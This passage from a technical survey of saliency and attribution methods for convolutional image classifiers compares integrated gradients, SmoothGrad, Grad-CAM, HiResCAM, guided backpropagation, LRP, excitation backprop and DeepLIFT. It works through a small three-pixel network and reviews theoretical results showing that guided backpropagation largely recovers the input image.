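They add that a feature with no effect on the function must get zero attribution, which they call Sensitivity(b), and that attributions must respect linearity. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) illustrates linearity with an ensemble of voting models, whose attribution should be the weighted sum of its members' attributions. The last requirement is symmetry, which means that two inputs must get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the image and the baseline.

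*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) justifies implementation invariance on the grounds that attributions might otherwise carry information about the architecture. This is a good reason if faithful attributions should reflect the network's behaviour, but not if they should reflect its internal process.

Completeness is a weaker constraint than it may seem, since it fixes only the total. Any path from the baseline to the input gives a complete set of attributions, and the small network shows how far these can diverge:

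| Baseline | Path | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | straight line | 6 | 1 | -4 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | straight line | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 0) | x1, then x2, then x3 | 4 | 2 | -3 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 0) | x3, then x2, then x1 | 5 | -1 | -1 | 3 |

In the last two rows, the pixels change to their final values one at a time, in a different order in each row. Pixel x2 supports the class in one order and counts against it in the other, although the network, image and baseline are the same.

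The argument for the straight line is a theorem that it is the only single path that always preserves symmetry. But Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over several paths gives other methods that satisfy all the same axioms. One such method averages over every order in which the features could change. For the function min(x1, x2) with the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, while the average over orders splits it equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also notes that the uniqueness results fix the class of methods and the path in advance. Later proofs also limit what complete methods can establish about a network.

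### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for object recognition. The output for the class should be near zero at the baseline, so that the attributions can be read as parts of the output. This is easiest to satisfy for a probability, since a class score has no natural zero, and they define their function as having values between 0 and 1.

A near-zero output isn't enough for a baseline, as they point out. A tiny adversarial change to a picture of a microscope can give it an output of zero for "elephant", but the picture still has plenty of structure, so the attributions would partly describe the microscope. The small network has a milder version of this problem. Its score is 0 for both baselines (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), so the advice gives no reason to prefer either, but x3 gets an attribution of -4 with the first and 0 with the second.

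In the second case x3 gets 0 because it has the same value in the image and the baseline, which makes the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ zero whatever the gradients are. With a black baseline this happens to every black pixel, so integrated gradients would leave the black ball blank, just as gradient times input does. A white baseline would reveal the ball but hide the white background. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) mentions an earlier attempt to fix this by averaging the attributions from a black and a white baseline.

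*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) connects the problem to what it means for a feature to be missing. A black pixel may represent missing information or part of a black object. Expected gradients avoids depending on one colour by averaging integrated gradients over many baselines, typically images from the data. A black pixel can then get an attribution from any sampled image that isn't black at that position. The attributions explain why the output differs from the output for a typical photograph, rather than for a black image.

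More recent proposals define neutrality by the network's output. In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue that a neutral input must lie on the decision boundary, where the network gives the competing classes equal scores. Their algorithm samples points on the boundary and selects one for each input. They tested it only on synthetic data, and it may be harder to apply to photographs. An image classifier's boundary can lie so close to a photograph that a person could not tell the photograph from a point on the boundary, which is why adversarial examples exist. A baseline at such a point would differ from the photograph by a faint pattern of noise, and the attributions would explain only the effect of that pattern.

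*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) also uses the output, but its reference is the uniform prediction, which gives every class the same probability (0.001 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes). The method starts at the original image and changes it step by step so that the prediction moves towards uniform along the shortest route in the space of probability distributions. It then adds up the gradients at these images.

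This removes the need to choose a baseline image, but the attributions are still complete only relative to the path's endpoint. The prediction there may not be quite uniform, and where the path ends depends on limits on the step size and on terms that keep the images smooth. Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six networks. On five of the networks, FRInGe had the best average on a measure of how well the sizes of the attributions match changes in the network's confidence as pixels are added. An older method based on blurring did better on the more common measures, which use only the ranking of the pixels.

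### Choosing a path

The straight line passes through faded versions of the photograph, and the network may respond erratically to some of them. *Attribution in Scale and Space* replaces fading with blurring, so the path runs from a heavily blurred image to the sharp one. It presents this as removing the baseline parameter, though the blurred image plays much the same role. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) keeps the black baseline but adapts the path to the network, changing the pixels with the smallest derivatives first to avoid regions that add noise. Geodesic integrated gradients (2025), which Martino and Tschiatschek include in their comparison, also derives the path from the network, measuring distance by how strongly the network's outputs respond to each change.

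Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, derive the path from the image instead. They use singular value decomposition to split the difference between the image and the black baseline into components. The path starts with the components that account for most of the difference, which mostly hold broad shapes, and adds fine texture last. The method took about 16% longer than ordinary integrated gradients and gave visibly cleaner maps. It did better than the other path methods in most tests that add or remove pixels.

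Kim and colleagues note that their path is optimal only for reconstructing the image, and that this does not make the attributions faithful. The same applies to the other paths. If a network responds to scattered texture, a path that suppresses noise in the map may also suppress part of the explanation.

A curved path can also give black pixels an attribution. On the blurred path, a black ball starts out greyish and darkens as the image sharpens, so its pixels can get an attribution. The same can happen on the spectral path, where a pixel may leave zero and return to it. Guided integrated gradients only changes the order in which pixels move from the baseline to their final values, so with a black baseline, a black pixel never changes and still gets zero attribution.

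### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the object and the background. Smilkov and colleagues consider two explanations. The speckle may faithfully show that the network relies on scattered pixels, or the derivatives may vary so much between nearly identical images that their value at any single image means little.

They found evidence that the derivatives fluctuate by gradually adding a very small amount of noise to a photograph. The original and the final noisy copy looked identical, and the network classified every image in between correctly. Yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed substantially along the way, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

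SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient maps of $n$ noisy copies:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $M_c$ is the gradient map. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

With enough copies, the result approaches the gradient of a smoothed class score, which is the average score over all noisy versions of the image. On the small network with σ = 0.5, h1 is on for about 99% of the noisy inputs, h2 for about 79% and h3 for about 8%. Weighting each unit by these frequencies gives a smoothed gradient of about (2.7, 1.2, -3.5), close to the (3, 1, -4) at the exact input. The average includes h3 because some nearby inputs switch it on, even though it contributes nothing to the score at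 the exact input.

SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity and does little to correct for saturation. For the saturated function at x = 2, noise with σ = 0.4 brings the input below 1 in only about 0.6% of the copies, so the smoothed gradient is about 0.006, while integrated gradients gives 1.

Smilkov and colleagues relied on visual inspection of 200 images. They found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of plain or integrated gradients, meaning that the highlights fell on the object. They acknowledge that they had no ground truth to compare with. Averaging would remove meaningless fluctuations, but it would also blur a real dependence on fine detail, and a viewer can't tell from the map which has happened.

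### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Another way to avoid the speckle is to stop before reaching the pixels. The last convolutional layer still has a spatial grid, and its feature maps respond to larger patterns such as heads or wheels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, use a network in which this layer leads to global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average, and then to a single fully connected layer. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of feature map $k$ at position $(i, j)$, $Z$ is the number of positions and $w^c_k$ is the weight of feature map $k$ for class $c$, then

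$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The map $M_c$ is the class activation map, or CAM. Reversing the order of the two sums shows that the class score is the map's average (Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero). The calculation is exact down to this layer.

However, CAM works only on networks with this design. To apply it to AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, Zhou and colleagues removed the final layers, added a new convolutional layer and the pooling, and retrained the networks. The error on the single best guess rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. The map then explains the modified network, which may not make its decisions the same way as the original.

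Grad-CAM removes this restriction. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replace the weight of each feature map with the average gradient of the class score over its positions:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM works for any network with convolutional layers, including captioning networks, where a word's score replaces the class score. If the network has the design that CAM requires, the gradient is $w^c_k / Z$ at every position in feature map $k$, and the sum inside the ReLU equals CAM up to a constant factor.

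Selvaraju and colleagues add the ReLU to keep only the evidence for the class. Without it, the maps sometimes covered other objects as well and were worse at locating the right one. However, the ReLU also makes a region that counts strongly against the class look the same as one that has no effect.

For VGG-16, the map is taken before the last pooling layer and has 14 by 14 cells. Bilinear interpolation enlarges it to the image's 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The smooth outline of a Grad-CAM heat map comes from this interpolation, not from the network. Placing a cell's value over its block also assumes that the cell responded to something there, although its receptive field is much larger than the block. If the cell responded to something near the edge of its receptive field, the map highlights the wrong place.

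### HiResCAM's objection

In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) object to Grad-CAM's averaging step. The same pattern can count for a class in one part of the image and against it in another, but Grad-CAM averages over positions to give each feature map a single weight, which discards such differences.

Grad-CAM can give its highest value to a position that lowered the class score. Suppose a feature map has two positions with activations 3 and 1, and the class score weights them by -1 and 5, so the score is -3 + 5 = 2. The average gradient is 2, so Grad-CAM assigns 6 to the first position and 2 to the second.

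HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

$$\tilde{M}_c = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. In the example this gives -3 and 5, the two amounts that make up the score. HiResCAM is gradient times input, applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels. If only one fully connected layer follows, the gradient is the layer's weights, and the products are the very terms that the network adds up, apart from the bias. Draelos and Carin therefore prove that for such networks the map shows exactly the positions that raised the score.

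In experiments on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 object classes, the distance between Grad-CAM's map and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and the network. HiResCAM's distance was always 0 because the true contributions are defined as HiResCAM's map. Grad-CAM's distances show that its averaging of gradients matters in trained networks.

People tended to prefer Grad-CAM's maps, even though these were less accurate. In a comparison of 250 pairs, crowd workers judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be more focused on the named object for most classes, and tended to find them bigger and smoother. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with the objects' outlines. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with the object should never be used to measure a map's correctness, because the network may have used the background.

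The objection is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets already have the design that CAM requires, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map at the last convolutional layer. Draelos and Carin had to modify a ResNet and a DenseNet to make the methods differ. VGG-16 has ReLU between its fully connected layers, so HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't apply, and the method can run into saturation like any other use of gradient times input. Even where the guarantee applies, it covers only positions in the last feature maps, and relating these to pixels still requires enlarging a coarse grid.

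## Altered rules for the backward pass

Several methods besides the gradient carry values from a class score down to the pixels. Like the gradient computation, they make a single backward pass through the network, but at certain layers they change the backward rule, which determines how a layer passes values to the layer below it. The changed rule no longer follows from calculus, so the method's designer has to choose it, and the choice affects both how clean the map looks and what its numbers mean.

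### Three rules for ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus used a method called DeconvNet in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to find out what a single unit had responded to. They ran an image through the network, set every activation in one layer to zero except the one of interest, and projected that activation back to the pixels. At each layer the projection takes three steps:

- Unpooling returns each value to the position that held the largest activation in its block. The forward pass records these positions, which Zeiler and Fergus call switches.
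- Rectification sets negative values to zero.
- Filtering applies the layer's own filters, flipped.

Their reason for the second step is that activations are never negative after ReLU, so a reconstruction of them shouldn't be negative either.

Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that DeconvNet's unpooling and filtering are the same operations as backpropagation through pooling and convolutional layers, so the two methods differ only at ReLU. There, backpropagation passes a value down if the unit was active in the forward pass, while DeconvNet instead passes it down if the value itself is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) required both conditions in *Striving for Simplicity* and named the result guided backpropagation.

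In the three-pixel network, all three methods start with 1 at the class score and multiply by the weights 2, -1 and 1, so these are the values that arrive at h1, h2 and h3. The methods then let different values through:

| Method | Passes a value if | h1 | h2 | h3 | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the unit was active | 2 | -1 | 0 | (3, 1, -4) |
| DeconvNet | the value is positive | 2 | 0 | 1 | (1, 2, -1) |
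| Guided backpropagation | both | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, 2, -2) |

The last step multiplies these values by the pixels' weights and adds the products. For DeconvNet, x1 has a weight of 1 in h1 and -1 in h3, so it gets 2 - 1 = 1. The pixel x2 feeds h1 but not h3, so it gets 2, and x3 gets -2 + 1 = -1. Guided backpropagation has only the 2 at h1 left, and the weights of h1 are 1, 1 and -1, so the pixels get 2, 2 and -2. Pixel values can still be negative because no ReLU is applied to them.

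The unit h3 was off and added nothing to the score, yet it changes two of DeconvNet's three values. The gradient and guided backpropagation both block the signal at h3. DeconvNet lets it through because h3's weight to the class is positive, which is the method's only condition. DeconvNet doesn't use the activations, so it would produce (1, 2, -1) for every input to this network. In a network with max-pooling, the switches tie the projection to a particular image.

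Springenberg and colleagues encountered this problem because their network had no max-pooling. DeconvNet did not produce recognizable structure from the network's higher layers, but guided backpropagation did, because the pattern of active units provides the image information that would otherwise come from the switches. Guided backpropagation also gave cleaner pictures on a network with max-pooling.

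Its maps also looked sharp in other comparisons. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found them the sharpest of several methods on VGG-16. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) describes a smaller improvement over the gradient on a 34-layer ResNet, with fewer high-scoring pixels. Both judgements are based on looking at example images.

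*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) offers a reason for the cleaner look. In its variant of guided backpropagation, a pixel stands out only if a path connects it to the output through units that are all active and have positive derivatives, so many more pixels are exactly zero than in the gradient. Displaying only the positive values for the small network gives the map (2, 2, 0), which marks the same two pixels as the backtracking trace.

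DeconvNet and guided backpropagation discard some real evidence. In the saturating function from the previous section, f(x) = 1 - ReLU(1 - x), the gradient at x = 0.5 is 1, which is correct. But the value that arrives at the ReLU on the backward pass is -1, so both methods discard it and give x an attribution of 0, although x is the only input. Like backtracking, both methods also miss that x1 helps the class by suppressing h2, and guided backpropagation gives x1 and x2 the same attribution.

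### Layer-wise relevance propagation

It is also hard to say what a value of 2 in a guided backpropagation map is an amount of, since the altered rules lose the gradient's definite unit. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the meaning of the numbers instead. Their method, LRP, begins with the class score itself and shares it out among the units below, then shares out each unit's portion, and so on down to the pixels. Bach and colleagues call these portions relevance and require the total to stay the same at every layer:

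$$S_c = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_p R_p$$

where $j$ runs over the units of one layer, $i$ over those of the layer below, and $p$ over the pixels.

This conservation requirement does not go far on its own. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, note that one could satisfy it by spreading the score evenly over the image or by giving all of it to the first pixel. On the small network, (1, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 0) both conserve the score of 3. So LRP needs a rule for dividing each unit's relevance. Write $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ for the product that unit $i$ sends to unit $j$ in the forward pass, and $z_j$ for the sum of these products plus the bias. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to the products:

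$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

A unit that feeds several units above adds up what it receives from each of them.

In the small network, the class score of 3 is the sum of the products 4, -1 and 0, which become the relevances of h1, h2 and h3. The pixels contributed 2, 1 and -1 to h1, which sum to 2, so its relevance of 4 is split proportionally into 4, 2 and -2. They contributed -2, 1 and 2 to h2, which sum to 1, so its relevance of -1 is split into 2, -1 and -2. Adding the two lists gives the pixel relevances (6, 1, -4).

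This map is the same as gradient times input, because under the basic rule the relevance of every unit in a ReLU network equals its activation times the gradient at that unit. For an active unit, $z_j$ is the activation, so $R_j / z_j$ is the gradient. The rule multiplies this gradient by $w_{ij}$, as the chain rule does, and by the activation $a_i$. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) states the equivalence for the original LRP rules, up to a scaling factor and leaving aside the adjustments for numerical stability. The basic rule therefore has the weaknesses of gradient times input, including saturation.

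Biases also break exact conservation. If a unit's products sum to 1 and its bias adds another 1, half of its relevance stays with the bias and never reaches a pixel. If the bias is negative, the inputs receive more relevance than the unit had.

Bach and colleagues worried about a numerical problem too. If a unit receives 10 and -9.9, the sum is 0.1, and the basic rule multiplies its relevance by 100 for one input and by -99 for the other. The epsilon rule limits this by pushing the denominator away from zero:

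$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

With ε = 1, a large value for such a small network, the map becomes (2.75, 0.625, -1.75). Its entries add up to 1.625, and ε absorbs the rest of the score. In the step from the hidden units to the pixels, h1 loses a third of its relevance, while h2, whose sum is smaller, loses half. The rule therefore tends to remove relevance that comes from weakly active units, some of which may be noise. As ε grows, the whole map approaches zero.

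Their other remedy handles positive and negative products separately, with weights α and β that add up to 1:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \begin{cases}\alpha R_j\, z_{ij}/P_j & \text{if } z_{ij}\ge 0\\ \beta R_j\, z_{ij}/N_j & \text{if } z_{ij}<0\end{cases}$$

where $P_j$ is the sum of the positive products that enter unit $j$ and $N_j$ the sum of the negative ones. The bias counts towards whichever sum matches its sign.

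The positive-only rule sets α = 1 and β = 0. At the class score, h1 is the only unit with a positive product, so it receives the full score of 3. The positive products feeding into h1 are 2 from x1 and 1 from x2, which gives the map (2, 1, 0). The map's values add up to the score, and none are negative.

Other weights give very different maps. With α = β = 1/2, an input that lowers a unit's sum still receives a positive share of the unit's relevance, and the small network's map is (1.25, 0.5, 1.25), in which x3 looks as helpful as x1. A negative β keeps supporting and opposing inputs distinct, but α = 2 and β = -1 give (11, 2, -10), where two of the values are more than three times the size of the score being divided. All three maps add up to 3, so we cannot use conservation to choose among them.

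### Deriving and mixing the rules

Deep Taylor decomposition was an attempt to choose a rule in a principled way. Montavon and colleagues treat each unit's relevance as a function of the activations just below it and approximate this function with a first-order Taylor expansion around a root point, a set of activations at which the relevance is zero. Each input's share is its slope times its distance from the root. Different restrictions on where the root may lie lead to different rules. For layers that follow a ReLU, the root can't contain negative activations, which leads to the positive-only rule.

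Pixels need another rule because they have a smallest and a largest possible value, and the smallest is often negative after preprocessing. Suppose the pixels of the small network range from 0 to 2. The image that gives h1 its lowest sum is then (0, 0, 2), with both supporting pixels at their minimum and the opposing pixel at its maximum. On the line from this image to the input, the sum in h1 reaches zero at (1, 0.5, 1.5). The input's differences from that point, multiplied by the weights, are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Scaled to add up to h1's relevance of 3, they give the map (1.5, 0.75, 0.75).

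So x3 now gets credit, because it is darker than it could have been and a brighter x3 would have weakened h1. The positive-only rule gave it 0. Gradient times input gave it -4 because that method compares x3 with black, whereas deep Taylor decomposition compares it with a brighter pixel here.

Montavon and colleagues prove, for networks with one hidden layer and no positive biases, that these maps are never negative and add up to the output. They acknowledge that the first property amounts to assuming that the network contains no evidence against the class. That assumption is false even for the small network, where h2 opposes the class. In a test on pairs of handwritten digits, one of which the network had to detect, the pixel rule covered the right digit, while a map of squared gradients put much of its weight on the empty border. But Montavon and colleagues had trained that network with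 the biases held at or below zero, as their proof requires.

The derivation gives one reason to change rules from layer to layer, since pixels and hidden activations have different ranges. People also mix rules for practical reasons. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of networks that classify tissue images, uses the epsilon rule with ε = 1 in the fully connected layer and the α-β rule in the convolutional layers. This seems sensible because the classes differ in their final weights, so a rule that keeps negative relevance there preserves the evidence against a class. In the convolutional layers, separating positive from negative products prevents the huge shares that arise when large products nearly cancel.

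On the small network, using the basic rule for the top layer and the positive-only rule below it gives (2.67, 1, -0.67). This map, unlike the pure positive-only map, shows x3 as evidence against the class, because x3 supports h2. It still does not reflect that x3 weakens h1. A mixture like this can be a reasonable compromise, but no single definition of contribution describes the resulting numbers. Anyone who tries several mixtures and keeps the best-looking map is selecting for plausibility.

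### Relevance as a probability

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, reach nearly the same positive-only calculation by another route. They imagine a random walk that starts at the class unit and steps down one layer at a time. From unit $j$ it moves to unit $i$ with probability

$$P(i \mid j) = \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}^+}$$

where $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit's value in the map is the overall probability that the walk passes through it, which Zhang and colleagues call its marginal winning probability. One pass computes these probabilities exactly, without any actual sampling.

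In the small network the walk has to go to h1, because h2 has a negative weight and h3 has zero activation. From h1 it goes to x1 with probability 2/3 and to x2 with probability 1/3, so the map is (2/3, 1/3, 0). This equals the positive-only relevance divided by the score of 3. In networks with biases the two can differ, because LRP counts a positive bias among the positive products. The formula requires non-negative inputs, and pixels can be negative once the average colour is subtracted, so Zhang and colleagues stop at a convolutional layer and sum the probabilities over its channels.

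Backtracking loses the proportions that excitation backprop keeps. In the small network, both methods reach only x1 and x2, but backtracking marks them equally, while excitation backprop gives them 2/3 and 1/3. In a fully connected layer, the two methods always select the same units if they agree on the units above. In a convolutional layer, CNN Fixations follows only the strongest channel, whereas excitation backprop's random walk can enter any channel with a positive product, so backtracking loses units as well as proportions. Zhang and colleagues used probabilities for a similar reason, because an earlier model of visual attention picked definite winners at each layer and could produce only black-and-white maps.

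Positive-only walks separate classes poorly. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, GoogLeNet's map for "elephant" also lit up the zebra. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues add a "non-elephant" unit whose final weights all have the opposite sign, and subtract its map from the original. In the small network, the walk from this unit goes to h2, then to x2 with probability 1/3 or x3 with probability 2/3. The difference between the maps is (2/3, 0, -2/3). The pixel x2 cancels because it has probability 1/3 in both.

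They then set negative values to zero, which leaves (2/3, 0, 0). The final map therefore hides the opposition from x3 again, after it was visible for one step of the calculation. This makes sense for their main purpose of locating objects, but it removes information that would help explain the score.

### Differences from a reference

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues propose, changes the ReLU rule in a way that does not discard negative values. It runs the network on the image and on a reference input, which plays the part of a baseline, and records how much each unit's activation differs between the two. It then divides the difference in the output among the differences in the inputs. Weighted sums are easy, since a difference of Δx in an input produces a difference of wΔx. At a ReLU, the standard version (the Rescale rule) replaces the slope with a ratio of differences:

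$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

where Δx is the change in the ReLU's input and Δy the change in its output. These multipliers combine from layer to layer just as derivatives do, so one backward pass is enough, and the attributions always add up to the difference in the output.

The ratio deals with saturation. When y = 1 - ReLU(1 - x1 - x2) and both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero, and setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1. With a reference of (0, 0), the ReLU's input changes from 1 to -1 and its output from 1 to 0, which gives a multiplier of 1/2. Each input then gets 0.5, and the two sum to the output of 1.

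DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in attribution. A ReLU with a bias of -10 turns on when its input passes 10. Gradient times input assigns the input a contribution of 0 just below that point and slightly more than 10 just above it, with -10 assigned to the bias. With a reference input of 0, DeepLIFT assigns the input only the small increase in the output.

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same result as gradient times input when the reference is zero and the network has no biases. Every unit is then zero at the reference, so the ratio of differences is the activation divided by the sum that produced it. This ratio equals the ReLU's slope, which is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. The small network has no biases, so with a zero reference DeepLIFT returns (6, 1, -4). With the reference (1, 1, 1) it returns (3, 0, 0), the same as integrated gradients with that baseline.

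Shrikumar and colleagues add a second version, RevealCancel, for cases where positive and negative inputs cancel inside a unit. For each ReLU it measures the effect of the positive inputs twice, once alone and once after the negative inputs are in place, and takes the average. It does the same for the negative inputs. They describe this as an approximation to Shapley values, the average over all orders from the previous section. The small network bears this out:

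| Method, with a reference of zero | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 6 | 1 | -4 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 3.83 | 1 | -1.83 |
| Exact average over all orders | 4.33 | 0.83 | -2.17 |

Part of the change comes from h3. For this input, x3 alone would switch it on, but x1 keeps it off. Unlike Rescale, RevealCancel accounts for this. When inactive units mostly contain noise, however, accounting for them adds noise to the map. In an experiment on DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues got cleaner results with Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer.

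As with integrated gradients, the result depends heavily on the reference. A black image is a natural reference for white digits on a black background, but Shrikumar and colleagues leave open how to find a good reference from data. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes an extension, DeepSHAP, that averages DeepLIFT over many references, much as expected gradients averages integrated gradients.

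### Sharper maps and missing evidence

The methods that give the cleanest maps of the small network are those that discard the most:

| Method | Map | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | (6, 1, -4) | any effect of inactive units |
| DeconvNet | (1, 2, -1) | negative values at ReLU; which units were active |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, 2, -2) | negative values at ReLU; inactive units |
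| LRP, positive-only rule | (2, 1, 0) | every negative product |
| Excitation backprop | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | every negative product; the size of the score |
| Backtracking | x1 and x2 marked | every negative product; all proportions |

The last three leave x3 blank, although setting it to zero would double the score. On a photograph, such pixels look like background, as they do under Grad-CAM's ReLU. Removing negative values probably also reduces speckle, because neighbouring pixels no longer alternate between positive and negative. Like SmoothGrad's averaging, this can remove real evidence along with the noise.

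Shrikumar and colleagues found signs of this drawback in a test on handwritten digits. They used each method to choose up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, to erase so that one digit would turn into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6. This requires knowing which strokes support one class more than the other. Guided backpropagation did poorly, and they suggest this is because it discards negative gradients. DeepLIFT did best with its RevealCancel rule and worse with its Rescale rule. The test favors DeepLIFT somewhat, since erased pixels turn black and black was also its reference, but gradient times input and integrated gradients had the same advantage and still did worse.

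Dropping negative values can hide opposing evidence and also produce maps that hardly depend on the class or on the network's upper layers. Later proofs show this second problem for some of these rules, and guided backpropagation in particular fails tests that randomize the weights.

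## What has been proved about these methods

A map that hides opposing evidence could still be useful if it depended on the class. Proofs from 2018 and 2020 give reason to doubt that the maps from several of the altered backward rules do, and other proofs limit what gradients and complete attributions can show. Each proof relies on assumptions, such as random weights or infinitely many layers, and none is about a particular trained network, so its relevance to a real classifier depends on how closely the classifier meets those assumptions.

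### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analyse an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one fully connected layer. All its weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Their first theorem is that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, regardless of the class being explained.

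The proof applies to one patch of the image at a time. Every filter that is active on the patch adds a copy of itself to the map, multiplied by the value passed back to it from the class score. If we treat the filter and the patch as vectors, the filter is active when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. Random filters point in all directions equally often, so the average of the active ones points the same way as the patch.

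A patch of two pixels with the values (2, 1) illustrates this. Of the four filters (1, 0), (0, 1), (-1, 0) and (0, -1), the first two are active and add up to (1, 1), which is a poor copy of the patch. With eight filters of length one, spaced evenly around the circle, four are active and add up to about (2.4, 1). With many more, the sum points in almost exactly the same direction as (2, 1).

The ReLU on the backward pass keeps this copy of the patch from cancelling out. About half of the values passed back from the class score are negative. The gradient uses all of them, so the active filters cancel on average and leave noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative values, and the remaining filters add up to the patch. Another class has positive weights for a different random half of the filters, but that half averages to the same patch.

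DeconvNet doesn't check whether a filter was active, so it averages over filters in all directions and also produces noise. With max-pooling, it behaves much like guided backpropagation, because the positions that pooling records mostly belong to active units. This fits the finding by Springenberg and colleagues that DeconvNet failed on a network without max-pooling. Pooling also discards some active units, and Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the texture-like patterns in DeconvNet's maps.

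The copy also depends on the local connections of a convolutional network, because the number of filters needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each filter. For a 3-by-3 filter on a colour image, which has 27 weights, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters would keep the error below 0.1. A fully connected unit on a 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 weights. Even after they shrank the image to 64 by 64 pixels, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

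The paper's acknowledgements thank Leon Sixt for pointing out an error in the proof of this theorem but don't specify the error. The central step, that the average of the Gaussian filters active on a patch points along the patch, is easy to check independently and is correct. The printed proof contains a slip, since it treats inactive filters as if ReLU projected them onto a plane, when ReLU actually replaces them with zero. Inactive filters add nothing to the average either way, so the conclusion still holds. The proof's simplifying assumption that all patches, treated as vectors, have the same length matters more. Without it, the map shows every patch at the same strength, however faint the patch was in the image.

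Nie and colleagues argue that the result carries over to deeper random networks because the values arriving at the first layer are still approximately independent Gaussians. They have no theorem for trained networks. They note that trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, so patches without those patterns are filtered out and the recovery is only partial. They also compared the weights into two randomly chosen units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 and found nearly identical histograms. They infer that every unit in the layer would produce almost the same map, so it would hardly matter how a class weights the units.

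This inference is weak, because two units can have identical histograms and still give their large weights to different parts of the image. The measurements support the conclusion better. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the maps for two random classes differed much less with guided backpropagation and DeconvNet than with the gradient. When an adversarial change to an image switched the network's label from "panda" to "busby", the gradient map changed considerably but the other two hardly changed. The gradient also fluctuates between images that look the same, so its larger differences don't make it faithful.

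Nie and colleagues conclude that the maps are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. That seems slightly too strong for a trained network, because its map does show which patches get through the convolutional filters. But those patches are much the same for every class, so they can't explain why the network chose one label over another.

### Positive-only rules and rank-one convergence

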